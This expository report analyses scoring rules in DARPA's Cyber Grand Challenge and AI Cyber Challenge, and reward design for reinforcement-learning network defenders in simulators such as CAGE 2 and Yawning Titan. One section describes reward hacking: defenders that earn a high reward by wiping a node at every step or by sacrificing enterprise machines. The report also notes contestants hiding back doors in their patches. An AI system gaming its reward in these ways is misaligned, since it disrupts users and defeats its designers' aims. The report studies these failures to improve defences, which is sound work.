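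Replacing a program set its availability to zero for one round. Price and colleagues wanted to imitate real organisations, where downtime is expensive, and to discourage machines from constantly replacing programs as a defence. The delay also gave rivals a round to download the new version and look for remaining flaws. In an example from Shellphish's slides, a replaced service scores 0 in the first round. In the second, its availability is 0.8 and it survives every attack, so it scores 0.8 × 2 × 1 = 1.6. A service that was neither replaced nor exploited would have scored 2 in both rounds.

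### Why doing nothing scored zero in the qualifier

The qualifying event had used nearly the same formula with a different security term. Each machine had 24 hours to analyse 131 programs and submit replacements. The organisers then ran their own attacks, one or more for every program, and gave a security score of zero to any replacement that failed to stop at least one of them. A machine that returned the original program unchanged therefore scored 1 × 0 × 1 = 0.

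In the final, the organisers stopped using their own attacks. They expected the machines to keep changing their programs, and an attack written for the original version was unlikely to work after the first round. A machine therefore lost security points only if a rival found and exploited a flaw in its programs.

Price and colleagues compare four strategies under the two versions of the rule. To calculate their figures for the final, they assume a single rival that does nothing, and they leave out the round a team loses when it replaces its software.

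| Strategy | Qualifier | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Patch perfectly and attack | 4 | 4 |
| Patch perfectly, never attack | 2 | 2 |
| Attack, never patch | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

Once the forfeited round is included, a machine that only patched would score less in this example than one that did nothing.

### When a patch was worth a round offline

The calculation below is this report's own simplification of the choice each machine faced, not the organisers'. It covers one service with n rounds left, including the round that a replacement would forfeit, and leaves out points for attacking.

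Suppose that, if the machine leaves the service alone, rivals exploit it in all of those n rounds with probability q and in none of them otherwise. The service scores 1 point in each round if it is exploited and 2 if it is not, so leaving it alone yields (2 − q)n points on average. Suppose also that a patch would stop every attack and leave the service with availability a. The machine then scores nothing in the first round and 2a in each of the others, for a total of 2a(n − 1). Patching scores more on average when q is greater than 2 − 2a(n − 1)/n.

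| Rounds left (n) | Patching pays if q exceeds, at a = 1 | Patching pays if q exceeds, at a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 56% |
| 10 | 20% | 38% |
| 20 | 10% | 29% |

For example, a service with 20 rounds left and a 25% chance of exploitation yields 35 points on average if left alone. A flawless patch yields 38 and is worth installing, but a patch that reduces availability to 0.9 yields only 34.2. The threshold resembles the one for isolating a suspicious machine, except that patching loses points at once and regains them gradually. If the service is about to leave the game, there is no time to regain them.

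Rivals managed to exploit only 20 of the 82 services, according to Price and colleagues, and many of those attacks worked for only some of a service's rounds. In the round-by-round data that DARPA released, about 1,420 combinations of service and round counted towards the score, and rivals successfully attacked at least one team in about 18% of them. That rate is between the two thresholds for 20 rounds, so on average a flawless patch was worth installing in advance, but one that reduced availability by a tenth was not.

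A machine could also wait and patch only the services that rivals attacked. Suppose it detects an attack after one exploited round and then installs a flawless patch. Over 20 rounds it earns 1 + 0 + 36 = 37 points on an attacked service and 40 on any other. At a 25% chance of attack, the average is 39.25, which is better than patching at once or never patching. Price and colleagues also conclude that patching in response to attacks would have produced higher scores in the final. They think patching first would make more sense where most services come under attack.

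Team Shellphish considered patching a program once it had been exploited the best approach in principle, but did not use it because attacks were hard to detect. The organisers reported when a program crashed, but a crash did not reliably indicate a successful attack, and an attack that read a secret might not cause a crash.

### How Mechanical Phish lost points by patching

Shellphish had its machine, Mechanical Phish, patch almost everything. If it had no attack ready by a service's second round, it submitted its best patch immediately; otherwise it waited a round so that the attack could run first. It then monitored the organisers' feedback on the patched program. If performance fell below a set level, it restored the original and never patched that service again.

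The team chose this rule because it expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the services, roughly the proportion that machines had crashed in the qualifier. The choice was sensible given that estimate, because with 20 rounds left and a 70% chance of exploitation, even a patch that reduced availability to 0.7 would have been slightly better than no patch. But the estimate was far too high, and because this part of the machine was automation that followed a fixed rule, it did not lower the estimate as the rounds passed and few attacks succeeded.

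Its patches also did more damage than the team had expected. Tests on the qualifier's programs had suggested that fewer than 2% of patches would break a program or slow it too much, so the team stopped checking patches before submitting them. In the final, the machine produced patches for 78 services. It had to withdraw ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much, and each withdrawal took the service offline for another round. Shellphish estimates that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime after submitting patches.

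Judged purely on threat mitigation, Mechanical Phish did well. Rivals exploited 12 of its services, the fewest for any machine, and it exploited more services than any other machine did. Shellphish later recalculated Mechanical Phish's score under other strategies.

| Strategy for Mechanical Phish | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch almost everything (what it did) | 254,452 | Third |
| Attack, but never patch | 267,065 | Second |
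| Patch each service after attacking it | 271,506 | First |

The team presents these figures as a curiosity, since every finalist could have improved its score with hindsight. Mayhem, for example, would presumably have scored more if it had not stalled. Comparing patching with never patching is still informative because the machine and the attacks stay the same. The machine would have gained 12,613 points by never patching, even though rivals would have exploited more of its services.

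The worst few rounds show how a defensive action can harm services it was not aimed at. In round 39, the machine patched a single service, and the measured performance of all its other patched services then dropped sharply for two rounds. The machine followed its rule and withdrew every patch, accepting the downtime this caused. It scored about 3,800 points over rounds 40 to 42, when an entry that did nothing would have scored 8,700. Price and colleagues describe a similar case in which one service used so much processor time that healthy services on the same computer appeared to be failing. A rule that judged each service separately could not tell whether a service had slowed because of a bad patch or because another service was using the processor.

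### The score for doing nothing

Team Shellphish also calculated that a team that connected and then stopped playing would have scored 255,678 points, slightly more than Mechanical Phish earned and enough for third place and $750,000. An independent analysis of DARPA's data produced a figure of 258,500, also enough for third. TECHx actually finished second with 262,036, and Mayhem won with 270,042.

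The two estimates differ because they count exploited rounds differently. Shellphish assumed that once an attack on a service had worked against any team, it would have worked against the idle entry in every later round. The other analysis counted a service as exploited only in rounds when an attack succeeded against a team.

Both figures leave out attacks that failed, or that teams held back, because every rival had already patched the flaw. Some of these attacks would have worked on an entry that never patched. Shellphish thinks there were few such attacks, since ForAllSecure patched only ten programs. An idle entry would also have raised its rivals' evaluation scores by being an easy target.

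Another weakness of the 258,500 figure is that it assumes perfect availability. Unpatched copies of the same program should have received identical availability scores, but Shellphish found that the teams' first-round averages ranged from 0.982 to 0.999. With Shellphish's average of 0.982, the lowest of the seven, an idle entry would have scored about 254,000 and finished just below Mechanical Phish. An idle entry could therefore plausibly have placed third, but this is not certain.

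*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, a 2019 survey, uses the result to warn that the way designers reduce security to a single number can promote undesirable behaviour. But Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* argues that nobody should judge DARPA or the contest by the outcome, which was hard to foresee because it depended on the other teams' scores.

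The scores suggest that immature machines were the larger cause. A perfect machine facing six defenceless rivals would have scored 568,800, and even the winner earned less than half of that. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but turned only 15 into attacks. If rivals had exploited every service in every round, an idle entry would have scored about 142,000 points under the same rule and finished last by a wide margin. Mayhem's result also shows that skilled play could beat idleness. It was about 11,700 points ahead of an idle entry after the first 30 rounds and finished 11,500 ahead, so its whole advantage came from those rounds.

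The rule still contributed, since an idle entry would have scored nothing under the qualifier's version. Price and colleagues suggest that keeping their own attacks in the final might have encouraged more defence. Idle machines would then have scored lower, but the organisers would have been rewarding patches against threats that the other players could not yet carry out. Leaving most software alone would have been good advice for an organisation that faced attackers this weak and valued uptime this highly.

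### Penalties that teams could not predict

Traffic filters were the least popular defence. Only two teams used them, and their few filters were very simple, cutting connections that seemed to refer to the secret data. Installing a new filter took the service offline for a round, just as a patch did, and the filter might then slow the service by an amount that teams could not measure beforehand. Filters for one service could also slow another. In interviews after the final, some teams told the organisers that they had given up on filters because they feared a heavy penalty.

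The organisers had expected almost the opposite. They thought teams would push heavy computation into the filters, and measured clock time to penalise this. They also kept the exact performance formula secret so that teams could not exploit it, and offered practice sessions from which teams could infer the effects. A cautious designer may respond to an unknown penalty much as they would to a prohibitive one. Price and colleagues now think this approach created too much ambiguity and recommend that organisers explain clearly what they measure.

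Secrecy did not stop teams from exploiting the measurements either. Many of the services were so small that a single extra page of memory could reduce availability to zero, so the organisers had padded each program with an unnecessary PDF and a calculation over its contents to provide some slack. Teams found they could remove this padding, and many patched programs used less memory and processor time than the originals. The teams used the savings for general-purpose defences, although the organisers had designed the penalties partly to encourage precise repairs of individual flaws.

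Availability also became a target because it was scored. One team's attacks entered an endless loop after stealing the secret data, which tied up the victim's processor and slowed its other services. Price and colleagues did not measure how many points the victims lost as a result. Several teams also hid back doors in their own patched programs in case a rival downloaded and installed one, but no rival did. A back door reduced its owner's score only if someone else used it, whereas a real customer would object to any back door in a security patch.

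### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored faulty patches

DARPA returned to the idea with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and gave teams access to large language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a final in which seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on widely used open-source software in C and Java. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. The organisers had planted 63 flaws across the scored tasks, most modelled on past flaws.

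The systems repaired source code that was not serving any users, so installing a patch caused no downtime and the organisers had to discourage bad patches in other ways. According to their scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), proof of a flaw earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6, with both values falling steadily to half by the deadline. A patch scored only if it fixed at least one known flaw and passed all the functionality tests. To count as a fix, it had to withstand every attack on that flaw from the teams and the organisers.

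Faulty patches could also reduce the points a system earned for accurate submissions. The guide's formula multiplies the total for each task by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. Suppose a system earns 8 points for one proof and one patch, then submits three patches that fix nothing. Two of its five submissions are accurate, so r is 40%, and it keeps 87% of the points, or about 7. If one in ten submissions were accurate, it would keep 34%.

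*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, describes false submissions as significantly degrading the score, but the formula is lenient until most of a system's submissions are wrong. At 50% accuracy, the loss is only 6%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the formula balances practical accuracy with freedom to try new techniques. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system Buttercup came second, reported 90% accuracy, at which the penalty for a task is 0.01%.

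A patch that failed to build, or that fixed no known flaw, counted as inaccurate. A patch that built correctly but broke some of the program's functions earned nothing and left the accuracy figure unchanged. The guide's justification is that programmers normally revise a patch that fails automatic tests. That is reasonable when the tests run before anyone installs the patch, but in 2016 a broken patch went straight into a running service, and the team lost points for every round it stayed there.

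Tests can also miss a bad repair. For example, a program with a double-free flaw releases the same piece of memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop the crash, but the program would use more and more memory as it ran. The guide explicitly rules out this kind of fix. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair, adds that the organisers checked patches by hand after the competition, so a patch had to do more than block the known attack and pass the tests.

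An idle entry would have scored zero, because every point required a submission. Systems could still earn some points for restraint, because the organisers sent out 13 reports of possible flaws, five of them false, and awarded up to 1 point for correctly judging a report, including by rejecting it.

### What the 2025 systems found and fixed

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The announcement at one point describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 and about 80% of the 54. These combined totals do not show what any single system could do. At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% found and 25% patched.

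The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize.

The results are good evidence that machines had become much better at writing patches. They provide little evidence about when a machine should interrupt a service to install one, a decision that also arises when a language model has to patch a live server. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote 11 patches for such flaws. DARPA arranged for the projects' maintainers to receive the reports, and in one case the maintainers had already found and fixed the flaw.

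## How the reward changes what a defender learns in simulated networks

Mechanical Phish, the third-placed machine in DARPA's contest, patched according to a rule its team had written. A defender that uses reinforcement learning learns its own rule through practice, so its designers steer it mainly through the reward function. They train it in simulated networks, where mistakes harm nobody and where they can change the reward, train again and measure how the behaviour changes.

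### Learning by trial and error

The agent trains by playing many short games, called episodes. At each step it receives an observation (a partial description of the network), chooses an action and gets a reward. Its policy is close to random at first. Over hundreds of thousands or millions of steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to a higher total reward more likely.

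The total usually gives less weight to later rewards. A common discount factor is 0.99, so each step of delay reduces a penalty's weight by 1%, and a penalty 69 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. The agent can therefore learn to accept a small penalty now to avoid a larger one later. But it has to receive the later penalty often enough in training for the algorithm to connect it with the earlier action.

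Much of the research uses CAGE 2, the second challenge in a series called the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes its network as 13 machines in three sections. The user section has five machines, the enterprise section has four, including one reserved for the defender, and the operational section has four, including the server that the attacker wants to disrupt. Firewalls force the attacker to go through the sections in that order. The defending agent sees 52 bits, four for each machine, and chooses among 145 actions. Most actions apply one of a few basic moves to a particular machine: analysing it, removing an intruder, restoring it to a clean state, or placing a decoy.

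The attackers follow scripts. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one attacker that knows the network's layout in advance and another that must search each section for a way through.

Yawning Titan is a more abstract simulator that represents a network as connected nodes. The defender tries to keep the number of compromised nodes low as the attacker spreads. The simulator omits most details of real machines, which makes it easier to work out why an agent learned a particular policy.

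### What the CAGE 2 reward penalises

The standard CAGE 2 reward consists entirely of penalties.

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Attacker has privileged access to a user machine | 0.1 per step |
| Attacker has privileged access to an operational machine other than the server | 0.1 per step |
| Attacker has privileged access to an enterprise machine | 1 per step |
| Attacker has privileged access to the operational server | 1 per step |
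| Attacker disrupts the operational server (an "impact") | 10 each time |
| Defender restores a machine | 1 each time |

According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the best possible total reward is zero, which the defender would reach only if it never restored a machine and the attacker never gained one beyond its first. The attacker always starts with a foothold on one user machine. The defender cannot remove this foothold, which the designers added to rule out trivial defences.

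With these numbers, restoring a machine carries the same penalty as leaving a user machine compromised for ten steps, or an enterprise machine for one. One impact carries the same penalty as ten restorations. Considered in isolation, restoring a user machine is worthwhile only if it keeps the attacker out for more than ten steps, which is impossible near the end of an episode. This is the same comparison as the one between C and L for isolating a suspicious machine, except that the designers chose both figures without a particular organisation in mind.

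A user machine also matters because the attacker needs it to reach the enterprise section. A perfect learner would account for that later loss, but Bates and colleagues suspect that real learners do so poorly, because the penalty for restoring a machine is immediate and the benefit comes much later. They also question why a compromised operational server carries the same penalty as a compromised enterprise machine, since an attacker on the server is far closer to causing an impact.

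The ratios between reward values probably matter more than their size. In a different simulation, *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin et al., 2024) found that changing the action costs changed the scores almost linearly, but the learned policy stayed stable as long as the costs kept the same proportions.

This reward accounts for availability only through the impact penalty and a fixed penalty for restoring, which is the same for a receptionist's laptop as for the operational server. *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) instead accounts for downtime by penalising a defence at every step that it remains active. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) uses a hard constraint that the defender must keep a certain level of the network available, which stops it from wiping every machine at once.

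### Five rewards and a common score

Bates and colleagues trained defenders on five reward functions and compared what the defenders learned. Three are sparse, meaning only a few situations earn or lose points. The other two are dense and respond to every compromised machine.

| Reward | In Yawning Titan | In CAGE 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-network (sparse) | +1 when no node is compromised | +1 when no machine is compromised and the attacker is in the user section |
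| Combined (sparse) | +1 when no node is compromised, −1 when all are | As above, and −1 for an impact |
| Total-loss (sparse) | −1 when all nodes are compromised | −1 for an impact |
| Per-node (dense) | −1 for each compromised node | Not used |
| Detailed (dense) | −1 for each compromised node, plus charges for actions | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

The detailed reward in Yawning Titan subtracts 0.5 for restoring a node, 0.25 for placing a decoy and 0.1 for doing nothing. It is a simplified version of the simulator's published example, which subtracts 10 for isolating a node and adds 0.5 for doing nothing. Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for the published numbers.

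Comparing agents trained on different rewards requires a common measure. Simulators normally count compromised machines at the end of each step, which can miss some compromises. Suppose two machines are compromised, the attacker takes a third, and the defender cleans one before the step ends. The usual count is two, although three were briefly compromised. The researchers' "ground-truth score" is the larger of the count during the step and the count at its end, which is three in this example. A lower score is better, and the score does not depend on the agent's training reward.

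They also measured worst-case risk, using conditional value at risk (CVaR). At the 5% level, this is the average of the worst 5% of results. For example, one policy might always leave 1.5 machines compromised, while another leaves 1 in 95% of episodes and 11 in the rest. Both average 1.5, but the CVaR is 1.5 for the first policy and 11 for the second.

For each reward and setting, the researchers trained 25 agents independently and tested them over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Most of the figures below come from agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

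### Sparse rewards in Yawning Titan

The Yawning Titan networks had 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes in a line. The attacker entered at a fixed node and attacked in 90% of steps, and its attacks never failed. The defender could scan the network, restore a node or place a decoy. The table gives the average number of compromised nodes, both overall and by who moved first in each step.

| Reward | Overall | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order |
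|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 |
| Clean-network | 2.69 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 |
| Detailed | 6.21 | – | – | – |
| Per-node | 6.29 | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 |
| Total-loss | 10.29 | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 |

The table omits the breakdown for the detailed reward because the published figures contain an error, an average of 8.73 compromised nodes in a network of 5. The comparison between sparse and dense rewards does not depend on this figure, because the per-node reward did about as badly.

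Agents trained with the two rewards given for a clean network clearly did best, and their worst 5% of results were also better. The per-node and clean-network rewards both reach their maximum when no node is compromised, and neither penalises actions, so the difference in results must come from how well the agents learned. With the per-node reward, average performance fluctuated about 20 times as much during training. One plausible explanation is that an agent can increase its per-node reward by limiting the damage and then settle into that habit, whereas the clean-network reward gives nothing for partial success.

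Bates and colleagues also checked whether positive points were the cause. In a 10-node network, they subtracted 1 from the clean-network reward, so that a clean network earned 0 and any other state earned −1. The agents did about as well as before. Making the per-node reward positive did not help much. In a further test, however, other constant shifts affected performance until the researchers changed how PPO limits its updates. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore lead to quite different training results, so designers cannot judge a reward only by the behaviour it would ideally produce.

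The total-loss reward fails because it gives the agent very little to learn from. The agent earns 0 whether 49 of the network's 50 nodes are compromised or none are. When the attacker moved first, agents with this reward earned an average of 0.0, the best possible score, while the attacker held more than nine nodes. Total losses also become rarer as the agent improves, so it has even less to learn from.

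The score does not measure how much the successful agents disrupt the machines they defend. When the attacker moved first, the best possible score was 0.9, because the attacker compromised a node in 90% of steps before the defender could respond. All 25 agents with the clean-network reward reached this score in the 50-node network by restoring a node in each of the 100 steps. This was the correct policy under the reward, which did not penalise restoring, but an owner could hardly use a machine that the defender kept wiping. A goal that counts only compromises had the same defect in the hospital example.

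Random timing made the problem harder for all the PPO agents, because the order of moves changed from step to step and the attacker sometimes moved twice before the defender could respond. In the 50-node network, the average rose to 18 compromised nodes with the combined reward and 27 with the clean-network reward. The best agent with either reward still kept the average to 0.94, while the best per-node agent allowed almost 28. Some sparse-reward agents therefore learned a good policy, but training only one agent would not reliably produce it.

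The harm from random timing also depended on the algorithm. With deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn to estimate the long-term value of each action, the two clean-network rewards averaged only 1.42 and 1.23 when the order of moves was random. This was no worse than when the defender always moved first.

### Fewer compromises but more impacts in CAGE 2

The results from CAGE 2 are less clear. Bates and colleagues used MiniCAGE, a faster version of the simulator with its bugs corrected, and the attacker that knows a short route to the operational server. The table compares PPO agents trained on the clean-network reward with those trained on the standard one. The last seven rows give averages per 100-step episode.

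| Measure | Clean-network reward | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth score | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Ground-truth score, worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Privileged access to user machines | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Privileged access to enterprise machines | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access to the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Impacts on the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Restorations of user machines | 62.93 | 16.31 |
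| Restorations of enterprise machines | 3.01 | 57.36 |
| Restorations of the operational server | 0.38 | 11.91 |

The ground-truth scores differ little, and their 95% confidence intervals (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51) overlap slightly. The agents' behaviour differs much more. The clean-network agents mostly kept the attacker among the user machines, whereas the standard agents repeatedly let it reach the enterprise section.

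Bates and colleagues consider the clean-network policy much better aligned with the aims of network security, because user machines have the fewest privileges and the least effect on operations. Its impacts on the operational server, which they describe as "slightly elevated", are 0.28 per episode, about nine times the standard policy's 0.03. The clean-network policy is probably better for a company whose confidential records are on enterprise machines. If the operational server controls dangerous machinery, the owner could reasonably prefer the standard policy, because a single impact might outweigh many stolen records.

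An owner who cares mainly about uptime has to weigh impacts against restorations of the operational server, since each restoration presumably interrupts the server's work. The standard agents prevented impacts partly by restoring it about 12 times per episode. Compared with the clean-network agents, they had 0.25 fewer impacts and 11.53 more restorations of that server per episode. If nothing else counts, this is worthwhile only when one impact does more harm than about 46 restorations. The standard reward penalises one impact as much as 10 restorations.

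The clean-network agents restored machines less often than the standard agents, but they still did so in about 66 of every 100 steps, compared with 86. They received no penalty for restoring a machine. Most of the disruption fell on users, who could lose unsaved work when their machines were restored.

The worse upper tail is a more serious objection. The paper defines this tail over repeated test episodes, but an appendix describes it as the worst 5% of policies. By the appendix's definition, the figure of 3.11 depends on one or two of the 25 trained agents. A buyer could then test several agents and discard the bad ones, if the simulated attacker resembled the real one.

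On the standard CAGE 2 reward, the standard agents lost less per step on average than the clean-network agents (0.99 points against 1.37), but their median loss was higher (1.09 against 0.97). Bates and colleagues attribute the clean-network agents' worse mean to impacts. However, they counted only 0.25 extra impacts per episode, which at 10 points each add 0.025 points per step, so some other loss must explain most of the 0.38 gap.

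Penalising an outcome also didn't reliably prevent it. In CAGE 2, the total-loss reward penalised only impacts, yet agents trained with it suffered the most impacts, at 4.93 per episode. Agents trained with the combined reward suffered 2.56. Again, this is probably because the agents received the penalty too rarely, or too long after the mistake, to learn from it.

### A language model as reward designer

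Experts wrote all of these rewards by hand. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to write rewards from a description. They used Cyberwheel, a simulator that lets researchers define the network, the actions and the rewards in configuration files. Their network had 15 machines, and the defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing.

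The researchers gave the model the existing reward file and asked how to make the defender more proactive. They wanted decoys to still carry some penalty, so they refined the request and got a second version.

| Action | Original reward | First proactive version | Second proactive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −5, and −1 per step | −5, and −1 per step |
| Place a decoy | −20 | +20, and +2 per step | −5, and −0.5 per step |
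| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10, and −2 per step | −10 |

The defender also lost points when the attacker compromised a real machine and gained points when the attacker hit a decoy. The model rewrote these numbers too, for a "stealthy" and an "aggressive" attacker. An impact was worth 50 points in the original file, 15 in the stealthy one and 150 in the aggressive one. Both new files also added 50 points for every later step.

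In the first version, "proactive" meant earning many points for placing decoys. A decoy placed at the start of an episode earned 20 points immediately and about 200 more over 100 steps, whether or not it delayed anyone. With the aggressive settings, agents with this reward spent 39.5% of their actions placing decoys, compared with 22.4% for the second version.

More decoys did not mean a better defence. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how many steps the attacker needed for its first impact. In 95% of test episodes, it needed more steps than the number shown here.

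| Attacker settings in the reward | Original reward | First proactive version | Second proactive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The second version did best with the stealthy and aggressive settings, and the experts' original reward did best with the original settings. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a defender should switch between policies depending on the kind of attacker it faces. The experiment does not test this, because the attacker followed the same script throughout and the settings changed only how heavily the reward counted the attacker's actions. A defender might do much worse against an attacker that was actually stealthy, since it would see fewer signs of the attack.

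The figures are also uncertain. Each comes from 50 episodes, so the 95% level depends on the two or three in which the attacker was fastest. The study does show that a language model can turn a vague goal into usable numbers, and that these numbers change what the agent does. But the first proactive version produced more activity without consistently delaying the attacker longer, and a person had to notice that placing decoys without a penalty was a bad idea.

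### Defenders that exploit their rewards

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward without achieving what its designers wanted. A defender that disconnects everything would be an example, but it is usually hypothetical because designers anticipate it and add a penalty or a constraint, as the graph-based and CyberBattleSim studies did.

The closest documented case is the behaviour of the standard agents in CAGE 2. Bates and colleagues suggest that the best way to protect the operational server under that reward may be to sacrifice the enterprise machines. The defender would repeatedly restore the machines the attacker had taken, keeping the attacker "stuck" there, close to its target. Bates and colleagues consider this strategy untenable in a real network.

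Their figures support the suggestion. The standard agents lost about 0.99 points per step, of which restorations account for about 0.86. Their other losses came to only about 13 points per episode, although the attacker gained privileged access to enterprise machines or the operational server about 30 times. If the figures come from comparable episodes, the agents must have reversed more than half of these compromises before the simulator calculated the reward. The reward did not count those compromises, but a real intruder might have copied a password before the agents reversed them.

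It is debatable whether this counts as exploitation. The agents prevented nearly all impacts, which carried by far the largest penalty, so they may simply have followed priorities that their designers would reject on reflection. Retraining them with a lower penalty for restoring user machines could test this explanation. Bates and colleagues also suggest that the sparse agents might prevent as many impacts as these agents if they explored better during training.

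*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, April 2026) draws on a workshop with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. To avoid the problems described above, it tells designers to justify each reward by reference to the defensive objective and to document the decision. A designer who had to explain in writing why restoring a machine carries the same penalty as ten steps of compromise might well choose another number, or at least hear from people who disagreed with the original one.

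They also recommend sparse rewards where the agent can reach the rewarded state often enough to learn from it. Network defence suits this approach because each episode can start with a clean network. To evaluate an agent, they advise examining what happens on the network, such as which machines the attacker reaches and where the defender acts, because an average reward shows only how well the agent optimised that reward. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes the target.

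Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited CAGE 4, a later challenge in which several agents defend a larger network together. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, they found that the simulator deducts one point for every restoration an agent requests, although the reward tables in its instructions do not list this deduction. It accounts for 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two defenders that researchers generally use for comparison. A reader of the instructions would mistakenly attribute those lost points to damage by the attacker.

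A restoration in CAGE 4 takes five steps, and the simulator discards any new command that an agent receives while it is busy, without an error message. If the discarded command was a restoration, the simulator still charges a point for it. Rice and colleagues tested a simple rule-based defender that chose the right machine to restore 65.2% of the time, by KEEP's own criterion, against 45.6% for KEEP. It recovered more machines than KEEP, but when it sent commands without waiting, it scored about 333 points lower, almost entirely because of these charges. The instructions do say to wait, so the defender's design was partly to blame, but the scores alone would make it look far worse at choosing which machines to restore.

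### From a simulation to a working network

Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulated and real networks into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap. The virtualisation gap covers differences in the machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap arises when designers convert a continuous, disorderly network into observations, actions, steps and rewards. A more realistic copy of the network narrows only the virtualisation gap. An agent trained in a perfect copy could still learn badly if its designers chose a poor reward or assumed that attackers and defenders take turns.

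Simulated users affect what the agent learns about availability. Hicks and colleagues warn that a defender trained without them may learn policies that stop attacks but seriously disrupt normal traffic. The agents that restored a node at every step in Yawning Titan are an extreme example, since that simulation had no users.

Simulators can also give the defender unrealistically good observations. Oesch and colleagues note that the CAGE 2 defender sees the attacker's actions by default. They changed the simulator so that it detected, for example, 50% of new user accounts but only 5% of new sessions, and found that the detection rates affected the agent's performance. They conclude that an agent may fail in a real network unless the rates in training match the real ones. Those rates would be hard for an organisation to estimate, because it would have failed to notice most of the relevant attacks.

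Attackers may also deliberately mislead the agent. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) describes a defender for a 10-node network that could isolate a suspicious machine or move it into a decoy network. Its reward penalised isolating or moving benign machines. The defender performed acceptably against the attacker it had trained with, but much worse when that attacker added simple deceptive actions that looked fairly ordinary. The carefully balanced reward did not prevent this, because the defender had not trained against a deceptive attacker.

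Even within one simulation, the same training procedure can produce very different defenders. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with its corrected training code, the average scores ranged from about −190 to −317, compared with −191 for the released agent. When they made the scripted attacker concentrate on causing impacts, the released agent's losses rose about sixfold. An organisation would need to test the specific agent it planned to install against attackers with different priorities.

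Hicks and colleagues cite a report from a British defence research programme in which an agent trained in the PrimAITE simulator had some success on PalisAIDE, a test network of virtual machines and physical hardware. Moving the agent there took considerable engineering work. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, so nobody has yet measured how much a defender trained on any of these rewards would disrupt an organisation's own users.

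## A replicated service that decides when to rebuild its own servers

An intrusion-tolerant system aims to keep giving its users correct answers while an attacker controls some of its servers, whereas the rewards in simulated networks mostly penalised compromised machines. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) describes one such system, called TOLERANCE. It runs the same service on several servers and uses security alerts to estimate how likely each one is to be compromised. It then decides, without an operator, when to rebuild a server from a clean copy and when to add another.

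Hammar and Stadler, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, consider it impractical to prevent every intrusion, so they aim for resilience instead. If an attacker controlled two of a service's nine servers all day but the other seven kept every answer correct, the day would be perfect by TOLERANCE's availability goal, though bad by a goal that counted compromised machines.

### Correct answers from partly compromised servers

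Under replication, every server holds a copy of the service and processes every request. The user's software accepts an answer only when enough servers agree on it. A compromised server can stop replying, delay its replies, send false ones or send conflicting messages to different servers. Such arbitrary behaviour is a Byzantine fault.

Classical protocols need 3f + 1 servers to tolerate f faulty ones, so tolerating one faulty server takes four. The protocol proceeds once three of the four agree. Any two groups of three share at least two servers, and at most one of those is faulty, so a non-faulty server belongs to both groups and prevents them from agreeing on different answers.

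Rebuilding uses up the same margin, because a server that is restarting cannot vote. If two of the four restart at once, only two remain and the service stops, even if no attacker has compromised any of them. *Proactive Service Migration for Long-Running Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (2008) identifies this problem in an earlier scheme by Castro and Liskov, which rebooted servers periodically whether or not anyone suspected them. It argues that, ideally, no more than f servers should be rebuilding at any time. A controller that considered each server separately could stop the service by rebuilding two at once, even if each decision was sensible on its own.

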